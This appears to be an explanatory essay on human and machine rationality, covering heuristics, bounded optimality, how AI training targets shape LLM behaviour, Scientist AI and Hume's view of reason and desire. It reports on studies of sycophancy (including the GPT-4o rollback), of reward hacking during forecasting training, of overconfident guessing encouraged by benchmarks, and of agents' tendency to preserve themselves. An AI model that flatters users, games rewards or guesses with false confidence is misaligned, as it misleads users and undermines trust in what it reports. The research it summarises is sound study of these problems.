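Bias is how far the method's predictions are from the truth on average. Variance is how much its predictions would change if it had learned from a different set of examples. Noise is the part that no method can predict. A flexible method can fit almost any pattern, so it usually has low bias. But it tends to fit chance patterns in the data, which gives it high variance. A simple method ignores some of the data and usually has more bias but less variance.

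Someone wants to estimate how many cups of coffee a new café sells on an average day. Cafés in the area sell 100 a day on average, this one really sells 110, and its daily sales have a standard deviation of 30. She has figures for three days. If she ignores them and says 100, her estimate has a bias of 10 and no variance, so its expected squared error is 100. If she uses the average of the three days, her estimate has no bias but a variance of 900/3 = 300, so its expected squared error is three times as large. The two methods have equal expected error with nine days of data, and with more than nine, the café's own average is better.

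Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1999) found a real case of this. They compared several methods on 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. One method, *take-the-best*, checks clues in order of how reliable they have been and decides by the first one that distinguishes the two options. For example, if only one of the cities has a team in the top football league, take-the-best might choose that city and ignore the remaining clues. The main comparison was with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together.

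Regression got 77% of comparisons right on the data used to fit both methods, and take-the-best got 75%. On new cases, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best to 71%. Take-the-best, the simpler method, used an average of 2.4 clues per comparison, while regression used 7.7. Regression had picked up more accidental patterns in the original data, which helped it describe those cases but made its predictions worse.

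Simple rules also need little experience. Simsek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, tested three families of such rules on 63 data sets and found that a few examples were enough to make substantial progress in learning them. This helps people who have bought only two houses or worked for three employers.

But the advantage of heuristics shrinks as data accumulate, and ordinary regression isn't the strongest method to compare them with. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2018) showed that heuristics such as take-the-best can be seen as extreme cases of Bayesian methods with very strong prior assumptions. Methods in between, which gave some of the information less weight without discarding it, predicted best. Likewise, in the café example, if the estimator gives a quarter of the weight to her three-day average and the rest to the local figure of 100, her expected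 squared error falls to 75, lower than if she used either figure alone. Gigerenzer is right that using all the data naively can backfire, but a machine with enough computing power could use them more carefully.

The same trade-off may explain why people worry too much about plane crashes and shark attacks. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that this tendency could reflect a rational use of limited time. Griffiths illustrates the idea with Russian roulette, played with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver. Someone who imagined outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities would need to imagine 38 rounds to bring the chance of never picturing the bullet below 1 in 1,000, and 51 to bring it below 1 in 10,000. If she imagined only a few rounds, she might picture only harmless clicks and decide to play.

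To reduce this variance, she can imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by the size of its utility, whether good or bad. Suppose surviving a round is worth 1 to her and dying is worth −1,000. The weights are then 5/6 × 1, or about 0.8, for surviving and 1/6 × 1,000, or about 167, for dying. She would picture her death more than 99% of the time, and a single thought would normally be enough to stop her from playing. This method introduces a bias, since she would greatly overestimate how often the gun fires. The trade-off is worthwhile for deciding whether to play, but not for anyone who needs the true probability, such as an insurer.

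### Asking in frequencies

Some errors may also come from how experimenters present a problem. Gigerenzer argues that people evolved to learn from events they encountered one at a time, long before anyone invented percentages. They should therefore do better with *natural frequencies*, which are counts of cases, than with percentages.

In the disease test, for example, a patient given counts of people instead of percentages only has to divide the number of sick people who test positive by the total number who test positive. The counts already reflect how rare the disease is, so she can't forget to include it.

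Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage (1995) gave people 15 problems of this type. Participants used correct Bayesian reasoning in about 16% of cases when the problems gave percentages and about 46% when they gave frequencies. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017) combined the results of many such experiments and found a smaller but still large improvement, from about 4% correct with percentages to about 24% with frequencies.

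The wording also matters in the Linda problem. Klaus Fiedler (1988) asked some participants how many of 100 people who fit Linda's description were bank tellers, and how many were bank tellers active in the feminist movement. About a fifth of them wrongly gave the second group the higher number, while about nine in ten of those who ranked the statements by probability made the equivalent error. Later experiments, including some that Kahneman ran with a critic, Ralph Hertwig, found that asking for frequencies doesn't always remove the error.

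Researchers disagree about why frequencies help. Gigerenzer's explanation is evolutionary, while others argue that counts simply make it easier to see that one group is part of another. Both explanations imply that people can do some probabilistic reasoning that the standard tests don't reveal. But by McDowell and Jacobs's figures, about three-quarters of answers are still wrong even when frequencies make the problem much easier, so bad wording can't fully explain the errors. People also often have to deal with percentages in real life.

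### Computers have limits too

Machines can be much faster than brains, but no machine can fully meet the classical standard of rationality, because some ideal methods cannot run on any computer and others would take far too long.

Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal method of prediction in the 1960s. *Solomonoff induction* predicts by a weighted vote among all the computer programs that could have produced the observations so far. Each program's prior weight halves with every extra bit of length, so simple explanations count for more. The method is *uncomputable* because some programs run forever without producing anything, and calculating the vote exactly would require identifying them. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

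Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which he introduced in 2000, is an ideal agent that uses Solomonoff's method to predict the results of its actions and chooses those with the highest expected reward. It is uncomputable for the same reason Solomonoff's method is. Hutter also described a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps, but it needs roughly t × 2^l steps for every decision. If l is just 100, 2^l is about 10^30.

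Ordinary Bayesian inference is computable, but it can be far too slow. A problem with 30 yes-or-no variables has more than a billion possible combinations, and each further variable doubles the number. Working out what causes what is harder still. Vul and colleagues point out that six variables can be connected in more than three million causal structures.

A *Bayesian network* saves work by recording only which variables directly depend on which others. Even so, Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is *NP-hard*, so every known general method can become impractically slow as networks grow, and most computer scientists doubt that a fast one exists. This is a worst-case result, and many useful networks are easy to solve. For difficult ones, programmers normally approximate the answer, often by drawing samples. They usually draw hundreds or thousands, whereas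 people seem to draw one or two.

Since no real machine can be perfectly rational, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard in 1995 that a machine can meet. They called it *bounded optimality*. For a machine M in an environment E, the bounded-optimal program is:

p* = argmax V(p, M, E), for p in P(M)

P(M) is the set of programs that M can run, and V is M's expected performance when it runs program p in that environment. Time matters because the world keeps changing while the program runs. A program that finds a perfect answer after the deadline may score worse than one with a rough answer in time. Russell and Subramanian showed how to construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines, using a mail-sorting facility as their example.

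Some program in the set always does at least as well as the rest, so a machine can meet this standard by definition. Engineers may still be unable to find that program, since the number of candidates is usually enormous. Lieder and Griffiths based resource rationality on bounded optimality, with the human brain as the machine. The same standard therefore applies to people and computers, but the best program is different for each.

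### Can limits excuse any error?

Critics object that a theorist could make almost any behaviour look optimal by assuming the right limits. In the driving example, every odd number of samples is the best choice at some sampling cost. A researcher who sees one person take three samples and another take eleven can call both rational by assuming a cost of 0.03 for the first and 0.01 for the second. A commenter on the forum post *Humans are stunningly rational and stunningly irrational* similarly argues that the phrase "within the limits of their intelligence" could excuse any failure.

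Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs developed this objection in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths. They point out that models of decision-making assume limited time, models of memory assume limited storage, and models of reasoning assume a limit on how many variables a person can consider. With so many kinds of limit in use, theorists can invent a new one for each awkward result. Bates and his colleagues would rather use one limit in every model, the amount of information a mental system can carry.

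Lieder and Griffiths reply that the mind does have distinct limits, such as time and memory. But they accept that adjusting the assumed limits to fit the data is a "double-edged sword". They recommend measuring limits independently, for example by testing a person's working memory, or, when that isn't possible, judging a model by how well it predicts results it wasn't built to explain. They admit that these limits are still difficult to measure, which can make their models hard to disprove in practice.

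Their best answer to the objection is a successful prediction. In one experiment, participants chose among bets whose payoffs were hidden until they clicked on them. A computer searched for the strategy that would give the best results for the least clicking. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the others, the computer found a rule that psychologists hadn't described before. The rule was to look only at the payoffs for the most likely outcome and take the first bet whose payoff was good enough. The researchers then looked for this rule in a follow-up experiment and found that people do use it in the kind of problem where it is best.

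Limited resources don't explain every error. After Griffiths's talk, the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked him about people who eat too much sugar and fat even though they know it is bad for them. They don't need more computing power to see the problem. Griffiths replied that he doesn't claim to explain all bad decisions this way. Own-side bias is also hard to explain this way, because it barely declines with intelligence and because building an elaborate defence of one's own opinion takes effort.

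In another commentary, the philosopher Matteo Colombo also argues that if people only approximate the best strategy, someone has to decide how close they must come to count as rational. The 86% figure for planning tasks could be considered impressive or disappointing. For these reasons, resource rationality works best for generating predictions about particular tasks. Without independent evidence about people's limits, it doesn't justify a general verdict that people are rational.

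### Better hardware would still do better

Even if people use their brains perfectly, a machine with better hardware could still outperform them. Lieder and Griffiths say that if human strategies turn out to be optimal, researchers could then ask whether evolution should have given people better brains. In the driving example, the slow mind and the fast machine each follow the best strategy available to it, but the slow mind gets a net value of 0.650 and the machine gets 0.959.

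In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) describes three limits that have shaped human thinking. People have limited time to learn, since even a long life offers less than a million hours of experience. They have limited computation, since each person has only one brain. They also have limited communication, since nobody can copy one brain's contents into another.

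Machines don't have to share any of these limits. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, learned from the equivalent of several human lifetimes of simulated play. Developers trained the language model GPT-3 on over 400 billion pieces of text, and Griffiths calculates that a person talking non-stop would need more than 5,000 years to say that much. Engineers can also copy what one machine has learned directly to another.

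Griffiths argues that several abilities considered essential to intelligence are really ways of coping with these limits. People learn quickly from a few examples because they have to. They divide problems into subgoals because they can't plan all the way to the end, and they rely on language and teaching because they can't copy memories to each other. A machine with enough computing power may not need subgoals, which could explain why Go experts saw no intermediate purpose behind some of the new AI systems' moves and found them alien.

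His clearest example is the Rubik's cube. Computers have shown that the cube can be solved from any position in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions fill a huge lookup table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, and their methods fit in a short booklet. Which approach is better depends on whether the solver needs to minimize moves or remember the method.

On the resource-rational view, we should also expect people to be weak in some subjects. Lieder and Griffiths write that evolution and learning improve people's thinking only where mistakes have consequences. False beliefs about astronomy or philosophy may never harm the person who holds them, so there is little pressure to correct them. A machine built to find the truth could have a large advantage in these subjects. The view therefore supports how people use their brains in everyday life, but it doesn't imply that human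 reasoning is as good as reasoning can be.

Better hardware won't free machines from trade-offs, though. *Humans are stunningly rational and stunningly irrational* points out that people look very rational next to an agent that acts at random, and hopelessly irrational next to one with unlimited computing power. The same is true of any real AI system. It will solve some problems perfectly but need shortcuts for others, and those shortcuts will give it its own biases. Some machines will also face the same limits as people. Griffiths mentions sciences with scarce data, such as cosmology, and software that has to adapt to a new user before she loses patience. He expects successful machines to learn more like humans in these cases.

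## What AI systems are trained for, and whether truth can be the target

Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, and training similarly favours whatever improves a model's score. Developers reward an LLM first for predicting text, then for giving answers that people like, then for passing tests. None of these is the same as being right, so a critic can argue that a trained machine has no better claim to rationality than an evolved brain.

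Evolution and training are alike in some ways. Organisms vary, and the genes of those that leave more descendants become more common. During training, an algorithm makes small changes to the model's weights to improve its score. Both processes repeat many times, with no direct check of any belief. A false belief can survive if it doesn't reduce an organism's number of descendants or lower a model's score.

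But evolution does test some beliefs against the world. An animal that misjudges the edge of a cliff may fall off it, while a model in pretraining only has to match human-written text. Natural selection gives very crude feedback, though, because only the number of descendants an organism leaves counts, whereas training can correct a model on every word. Developers also choose the training target, so they can replace it if they find a better one.

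### Pretraining rewards predicting what people write

In pretraining, the model's loss on each piece of text is −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Lower is better. Suppose 70% of the texts that mention the eyesight of bats call them blind, which is false, and the other 30% describe it correctly. If a model gives the falsehood a probability of q and the correct description 1 − q, its average loss is:

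L(q) = −0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero when q = 0.7. The best predictor therefore gives the falsehood a probability of 0.7 and has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gave the falsehood a probability of only 0.1 would have an average loss of 1.64, and training would push it towards the common mistake.

*Everything Is Prediction* notes that this loss is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning it rewards honest probabilities, as the Brier score does. In pretraining, however, those probabilities are about what people write.

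Predicting text well still takes a lot of knowledge about the world. To continue a worked physics problem, a model has to get the physics right. It can also learn who tends to write what, so it might give the bat falsehood a probability of 0.7 in casual conversation and 0.05 in a zoology textbook. In that case the model contains the correct information, and later training affects whether users get that or the falsehood.

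A model's tendency to favour likely text can also interfere with tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. *Embers of autoregression* (2024) gives the example of rot-13, a code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. Each coded message has exactly one correct decoding, however odd it sounds. But by Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given an input is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output), so any uncertainty about the first term lets the second pull the model towards ordinary-sounding sentences. GPT-4, a model from 2023, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

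A language model trained on perfectly accurate text would still make some errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the LLM DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Researchers call such a plausible falsehood a *hallucination*.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen a particular one often enough in training can't work it out. Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how often this happens. If 20 of the first 100 birds a birdwatcher sees belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

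They also prove, more generally, that when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, a well-calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would fail to tell valid statements from invalid ones. A program could avoid errors completely by looking up answers in a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else. But pretraining would never produce such a program, because it would predict text very badly.

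In the mathematical framework that Kalai and Santosh Vempala used in earlier work, a fact is a statement that the source documents can contain. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a model trained on Wikipedia therefore counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. This standard can classify a true statement as a hallucination and treats any false statement in Wikipedia as a fact.

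### Approval as a target

Before RLHF, most developers use *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model to predict good answers to a wide range of requests. RLHF then rewards the answers that people are predicted to prefer. People often prefer true answers, but they can't always recognise them, and many like to hear that they are right. A model can therefore raise its score by agreeing with users or flattering them even when this makes its answers less accurate, which is called sycophancy.

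*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants for sycophancy, meaning answers that matched users' views, gave way to their factual claims or copied their mistakes. They found it in all five, and found that people often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer. Philippe Laban and colleagues asked models "are you sure?" after they had answered. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), this changed 46% of answers on average across ten models and seven tasks.

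OpenAI ran into the problem on a large scale in April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. On 24 and 25 April it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

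OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before the launch, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' response. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

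Approval therefore counted in both the training reward and the decision to launch. But this is OpenAI's own early assessment, and because OpenAI made several changes at once, it doesn't show how much damage the ratings did by themselves.

More recent research suggests that preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. They measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user argued against it, how often it agreed with the user's stated opinions, and how often it protected the user's self-image when giving advice. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, each model's score was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

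The scores of OLMo 3, the model that changed most in the later stages, were:

| Sycophancy test | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer under pressure | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

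The last stage of training, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, raised the model's agreement with users' opinions much more than preference training did, although nobody had designed it to please anyone.

Despite these results, user ratings may still have contributed to the sycophancy at OpenAI, because the three models learned from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, while OpenAI used ratings from a huge number of ordinary users. The example answers in supervised fine-tuning also often come from older AI models, which may have learned sycophancy in their own preference training.

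Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured different behaviours. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 model versions from five families, with and without a sentence claiming that a particular option was right. Models that had only been pretrained already gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from an unreliable source. This is reasonable up to a point, since an expert's opinion is evidence.

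Models seem to develop the tendency to give in during a conversation after pretraining. When Yao and colleagues objected to an answer without offering a reason or an alternative, the pretrained models mostly kept it, while every model with further training dropped correct answers more often than its pretrained version did.

They also measured how strongly a model initially favoured its answer. Suppose it considers the right answer eight times as likely as a particular wrong one. A claim that makes the wrong answer four times as likely relative to the right one still leaves the right answer ahead by two to one, but a claim that makes it ten times as likely changes the model's choice. A Bayesian who treated an objection as evidence would therefore keep most of her firmly held answers and give up more of the doubtful ones. When the user named a different answer, most of the models with further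 training gave up firm and doubtful answers at nearly the same rate, so they were complying with the user rather than weighing evidence.

The two studies still don't fully agree. In Yang and colleagues' tests, pretrained models abandoned 59% to 78% of their correct answers under pressure, while Yao and colleagues found that such models mostly kept theirs. Yang's team used increasingly strong rebuttals, some with justifications and citations, and had another AI model grade free-form answers, which may account for the difference. Tone may matter as well. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper reporting that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

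### Why models guess

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks comes closer to rewarding truth, because the answer to a mathematics problem is right or wrong regardless of whether people like it. But the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that this rewards a model for being right but not for honestly reporting how likely its answer is to be right, so developers should expect overconfident models.

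Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, also give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, which is higher than the 0 for "I don't know" even when the model is guessing a birthday and p is only 1/365.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses and gets ten more right, so it scores 70 and ranks higher, though it has given 30 false answers.

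Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in advance that it should answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile if this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and cancelling the −pt on both sides leaves p > t.

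If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) A model with 80% confidence should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70% confidence, its expected score is −0.2 points, so it should abstain. Under this rule, the model that abstains in the earlier example still scores 60, while the one that guesses falls to 60 + 10 − 30 × 3 = −20.

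Some exams for people, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, deduct marks for wrong answers. Most AI benchmarks don't. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular ones and found that nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The researchers think adding a few special tests for hallucination won't help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. Giving models a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn credit when the search finds nothing.

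This argument shows what a good test-taker would do, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing by real models comes from benchmarks. There is some evidence that later training can worsen calibration. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning. But later training also reduces some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

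### Rewarding honest probabilities

The best reply to the critic is that developers can change what they train a model for. A penalty for wrong answers trains a model when not to answer, while the Brier score also rewards accurate confidence estimates.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a probability p and reports q. If the event happens, her Brier score is (1 − q)², and if it doesn't, her score is q². By her own estimate, her expected score is:

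p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

She can't change the second term, p(1 − p), which comes from her uncertainty about the event. The first term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Lower scores are better, so she should always report what she believes. If she thinks there is a 70% chance of rain, saying so gives her an expected score of 0.21. Saying 90% gives her 0.25, and claiming certainty gives her 0.30.

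Pretraining also rewards honest probabilities, but it scores them against the next word somebody wrote, whereas a forecaster's score depends on what happened.

Developers need to be careful when they apply this to models that choose their own answers. If the reward depends only on how well the stated confidence matches the result, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and saying that it has 0% confidence in it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) starts from the ordinary reward for correct answers and considers models that also state their confidence. One way to combine the two is to subtract the Brier score from the reward for a correct answer. A model that is right with probability p and states a confidence of q then has an expected reward of:

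p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

The model maximises this by choosing the answer most likely to be right, which makes p as large as possible, and then stating its real confidence. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that adding a Brier score to the reward for correctness has improved both accuracy and calibration.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compared such rewards by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 50,000 open-ended forecasting questions and 2,000 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. On the open-ended questions, the combined reward produced more accurate answers than the Brier score alone, with equally good Brier scores. It also led the model to make low-confidence guesses on hard questions, so the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time. The yes-or-no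 questions used the Brier score alone, because the model only had to give the probability of a named event and couldn't choose an easy wrong answer.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model with 14 billion weights on yes-or-no questions in the same way. When the model failed to give a usable probability, the researchers gave it the worst possible score, 1, in one version and 0.25, the score for answering 50%, in another. An honest forecast of probability p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is never above 0.25, so even under the gentler rule, avoiding an answer never improves the expected score. The survey reports that one model of this size matched the accuracy of larger leading models and had better calibration.

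Small details in the reward can undo its guarantee of honesty. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that penalising badly formatted answers doesn't change which forecast is best, since a valid forecast avoids the penalty. But an alternative logarithmic score loses its exact guarantee if developers cap the loss for very small probabilities.

Forecasting also provides much less feedback than pretraining. Each question gives one result, often months later. Developers can avoid the wait by training on past events, but the model may remember the outcome from pretraining instead of predicting it. According to the survey, nobody has yet tested whether the Qwen-style training on news questions carries over to live tournaments against expert forecasters.

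A correct forecast can also follow bad reasoning. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model had to predict which of two research ideas would do better. A random guess is right half the time, and reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever reasoning preceded the correct guess. When the researchers used reinforcement learning alone, the model consistently earned reward without doing the task properly, and its written reasoning was incomplete, so they had to train it on examples of good reasoning first.

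### Teaching models to imitate an ideal reasoner

Developers can also train a model on the reasoning process they want. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using a flight recommendation game. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated customer and then learns which one she wanted. The flights differ in departure time, length, number of stops and price, and the assistant has to work out from her choices how much she cares about each.

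There are 624 possible sets of preferences, few enough for a program to apply Bayes' rule exactly. It starts by treating them all as equally likely. If the customer chooses a $750 direct flight over a $100 flight with two stops, the program rules out every set of preferences that would have favoured the cheap flight. It then recommends the best flight given those that remain. After five rounds, it picks the right flight 81% of the time, compared with 47% for human participants and 33% for random guessing.

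Most of the LLMs hardly improved after the first round. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, for example that everyone wants the cheapest flight. Qiu and colleagues then trained three small LLMs in two ways. In one version the models learned from records in which the assistant always gave the correct answer. In the other they learned from the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its mistakes. Accuracy after five rounds was:

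| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian program makes mistakes, but it is a better teacher than one that is always right because its guesses depend only on what the customer has chosen so far. A model that copies it can learn how evidence should lead to a recommendation. In the first round, the correct answer depends on preferences that the assistant has had no chance to learn, so a model that copies the always-correct teacher learns to commit to answers that its evidence doesn't support.

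Training on the Bayesian program's guesses also helped with other tasks. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% at recommending hotels and from 54% to 73% in an online shopping task with real products. With training on correct answers, it rose only to 53% and 61%. When real people chose the flights, their choices didn't always fit the preferences they had stated. A Bayesian reasoner is ideal only if its assumptions are true, and the program had assumed that customers were perfectly consistent. On these choices, the models trained on its guesses did better than the program itself.

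Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, looked inside the trained version of Gemma to see whether it was reasoning this way. It made the same recommendation as the Bayesian program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. When it disagreed, it usually picked the program's second choice. The researchers could read estimates of the customer's preferences from the model's middle layers. Changing these estimates affected its recommendations, though no single layer controlled the result. Copying the estimates into the version trained on correct answers made that version more Bayesian, but still less so than the first.

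*Everything Is Prediction* notes that ordinary LLMs' predictions can change when the same examples appear in a different order, which shouldn't happen in a consistent Bayesian. On the flight task, shuffling the evidence made no significant difference to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. But these are small models from 2024, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger models, or models trained to reason in words, would benefit as much.

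How well imitation works also depends on what the model copies. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) compared models that copied Bayesian programs with models that copied an ordinary LLM. The models that copied the LLM had the lowest prediction error in training because its outputs were easy to predict, even though it succeeded on only 0.2% of attempts at one of the two tasks. A model trained on human text can likewise become very good at predicting people's mistakes.

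### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues go much further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They propose *Scientist AI*, a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Its world model would generate theories about what causes what, and its inference machine would use these theories to answer questions and estimate how certain the answers are.

A Scientist AI would treat human writing as evidence to be explained. If 70% of texts call bats blind, a pretrained LLM learns to continue such sentences the same way. A Scientist AI would compare explanations for the texts, such as bats being blind or people repeating a popular myth. Because bats react to things they could only have seen, it could conclude that the claim is probably false even though most writers repeat it.

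Bengio and colleagues are mainly concerned with safety. They argue that powerful agents will tend to preserve themselves and may come into conflict with people, and that systems trained to imitate humans could inherit or amplify human faults. A Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another system's planned action would cause harm, and blocking the action if the risk was too high.

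One objection is that people would soon turn it into an agent. A program could query it for the action most likely to achieve some goal, take that action, and repeat. Bengio and his colleagues propose safeguards against unexpected goal-seeking, but those can't stop a user who sets up such a loop deliberately. Gwern Branwen argued in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would have strong reasons to build agents. Businesses pay for completed work, and a system that can choose its own experiments and decide what to think about may also learn faster.

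Limited computation is another obstacle. Like any real machine, a Scientist AI would have to approximate Bayesian inference, and nothing guarantees that its uncertainty estimates would reflect the resulting errors.

It is also hard to make sure that an AI system's answers are about the world. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this difficulty in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). If developers train the part of the system that answers questions on cases where people know the answer, it could learn either to report what the system's internal model of the world implies or to predict what a person would say. Both would do equally well in training. They would give different answers only where people are mistaken, which is where a more rational machine would be most useful.

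### Questions nobody can check quickly

All these methods work best when someone can eventually check the answer. A computer can check a proof in seconds, and an election forecast has a result within months. But nobody can score a forecast about the climate in 2100 in time to use the score for training. And nobody can ever check whether a country would be richer if it had stayed out of a trade agreement, because that would mean rerunning the last fifty years without it.

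People sometimes disagree about what counts as a correct answer, as they do with Newcomb's problem and many moral and political questions. In the flight game, researchers could start by treating 624 possibilities as equally likely, but there is no agreed list of possible answers to whether a war was justified, let alone an agreed probability for each.

Developers can ask experts to rate answers to questions that can't be checked, but then the model is again learning to say what its judges find convincing. They can also hope that training on checkable questions will improve answers to the others. It is encouraging that training on flights also improved performance on hotels and shopping, but those tasks had known answers too, and without them Qiu and colleagues couldn't have told whether the training had worked.

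## Whether reason alone leads to good values

Nobody can check a machine's answer to a moral question the way a program checks a proof. This would matter less if good reasoning led to good values by itself, because developers could then train a machine to reason well and let it work out what is worth doing. Philosophers have disagreed about this since the eighteenth century, when David Hume argued that reason can't set anyone's ultimate goals and Immanuel Kant argued that it can.

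People who apply the dispute to machines often conflate three claims: that a highly intelligent mind with terrible goals is possible, that engineers are likely to build one, and that knowing what is right would motivate such a mind to do what is right. Someone can think such a mind is possible but unlikely to be built, or expect a machine to understand ethics perfectly but doubt that it would be motivated to act ethically.

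### Hume on reason and desire

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume divided reasoning into two kinds: abstract reasoning, as in mathematics, and reasoning from experience about causes and effects. He argued that neither is enough to make anyone act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he owes. A walker who learns that a mushroom is poisonous leaves it alone because she doesn't want to be ill. Hume called reason "the slave of the passions" because he thought it shows people how to get what they want but can't make them want anything by itself.

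He also argued that a desire can't be true or false, because it doesn't represent anything. It can be unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it rests on a false belief. The woman who reaches for a bottle of petrol because she thinks it is gin will stop wanting it once she learns what it is. But Hume held that a man could know all the facts and still prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger without going against reason. Hume didn't defend such a man, but he thought people condemn him because of their moral feelings rather than reason.

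One objection to Hume's view is that a belief alone sometimes seems enough to make someone act. A person who remembers promising to visit a friend may go even though she would much rather stay at home. Hume's followers reply that she must also have a standing desire to keep her promises. They may be right, but they can suggest a suitable desire for any action, which makes their theory hard to test.

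### Two agents with the same beliefs

Suppose two AI systems are each deciding how to launch a new drug for a condition that affects 100,000 people, 10,000 of them at high risk. Both believe that the drug would prevent 20 deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients and 1 death per 1,000 other patients. Both think there is a 40% chance that the drug has a side effect that kills 5 in every 1,000 people who take it. These beliefs are well calibrated. One system maximises lives saved, while the other maximises sales, at $100 per patient.

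| Who gets the drug | Net lives saved if there is no side effect | Net lives saved if there is one | Expected net lives saved | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
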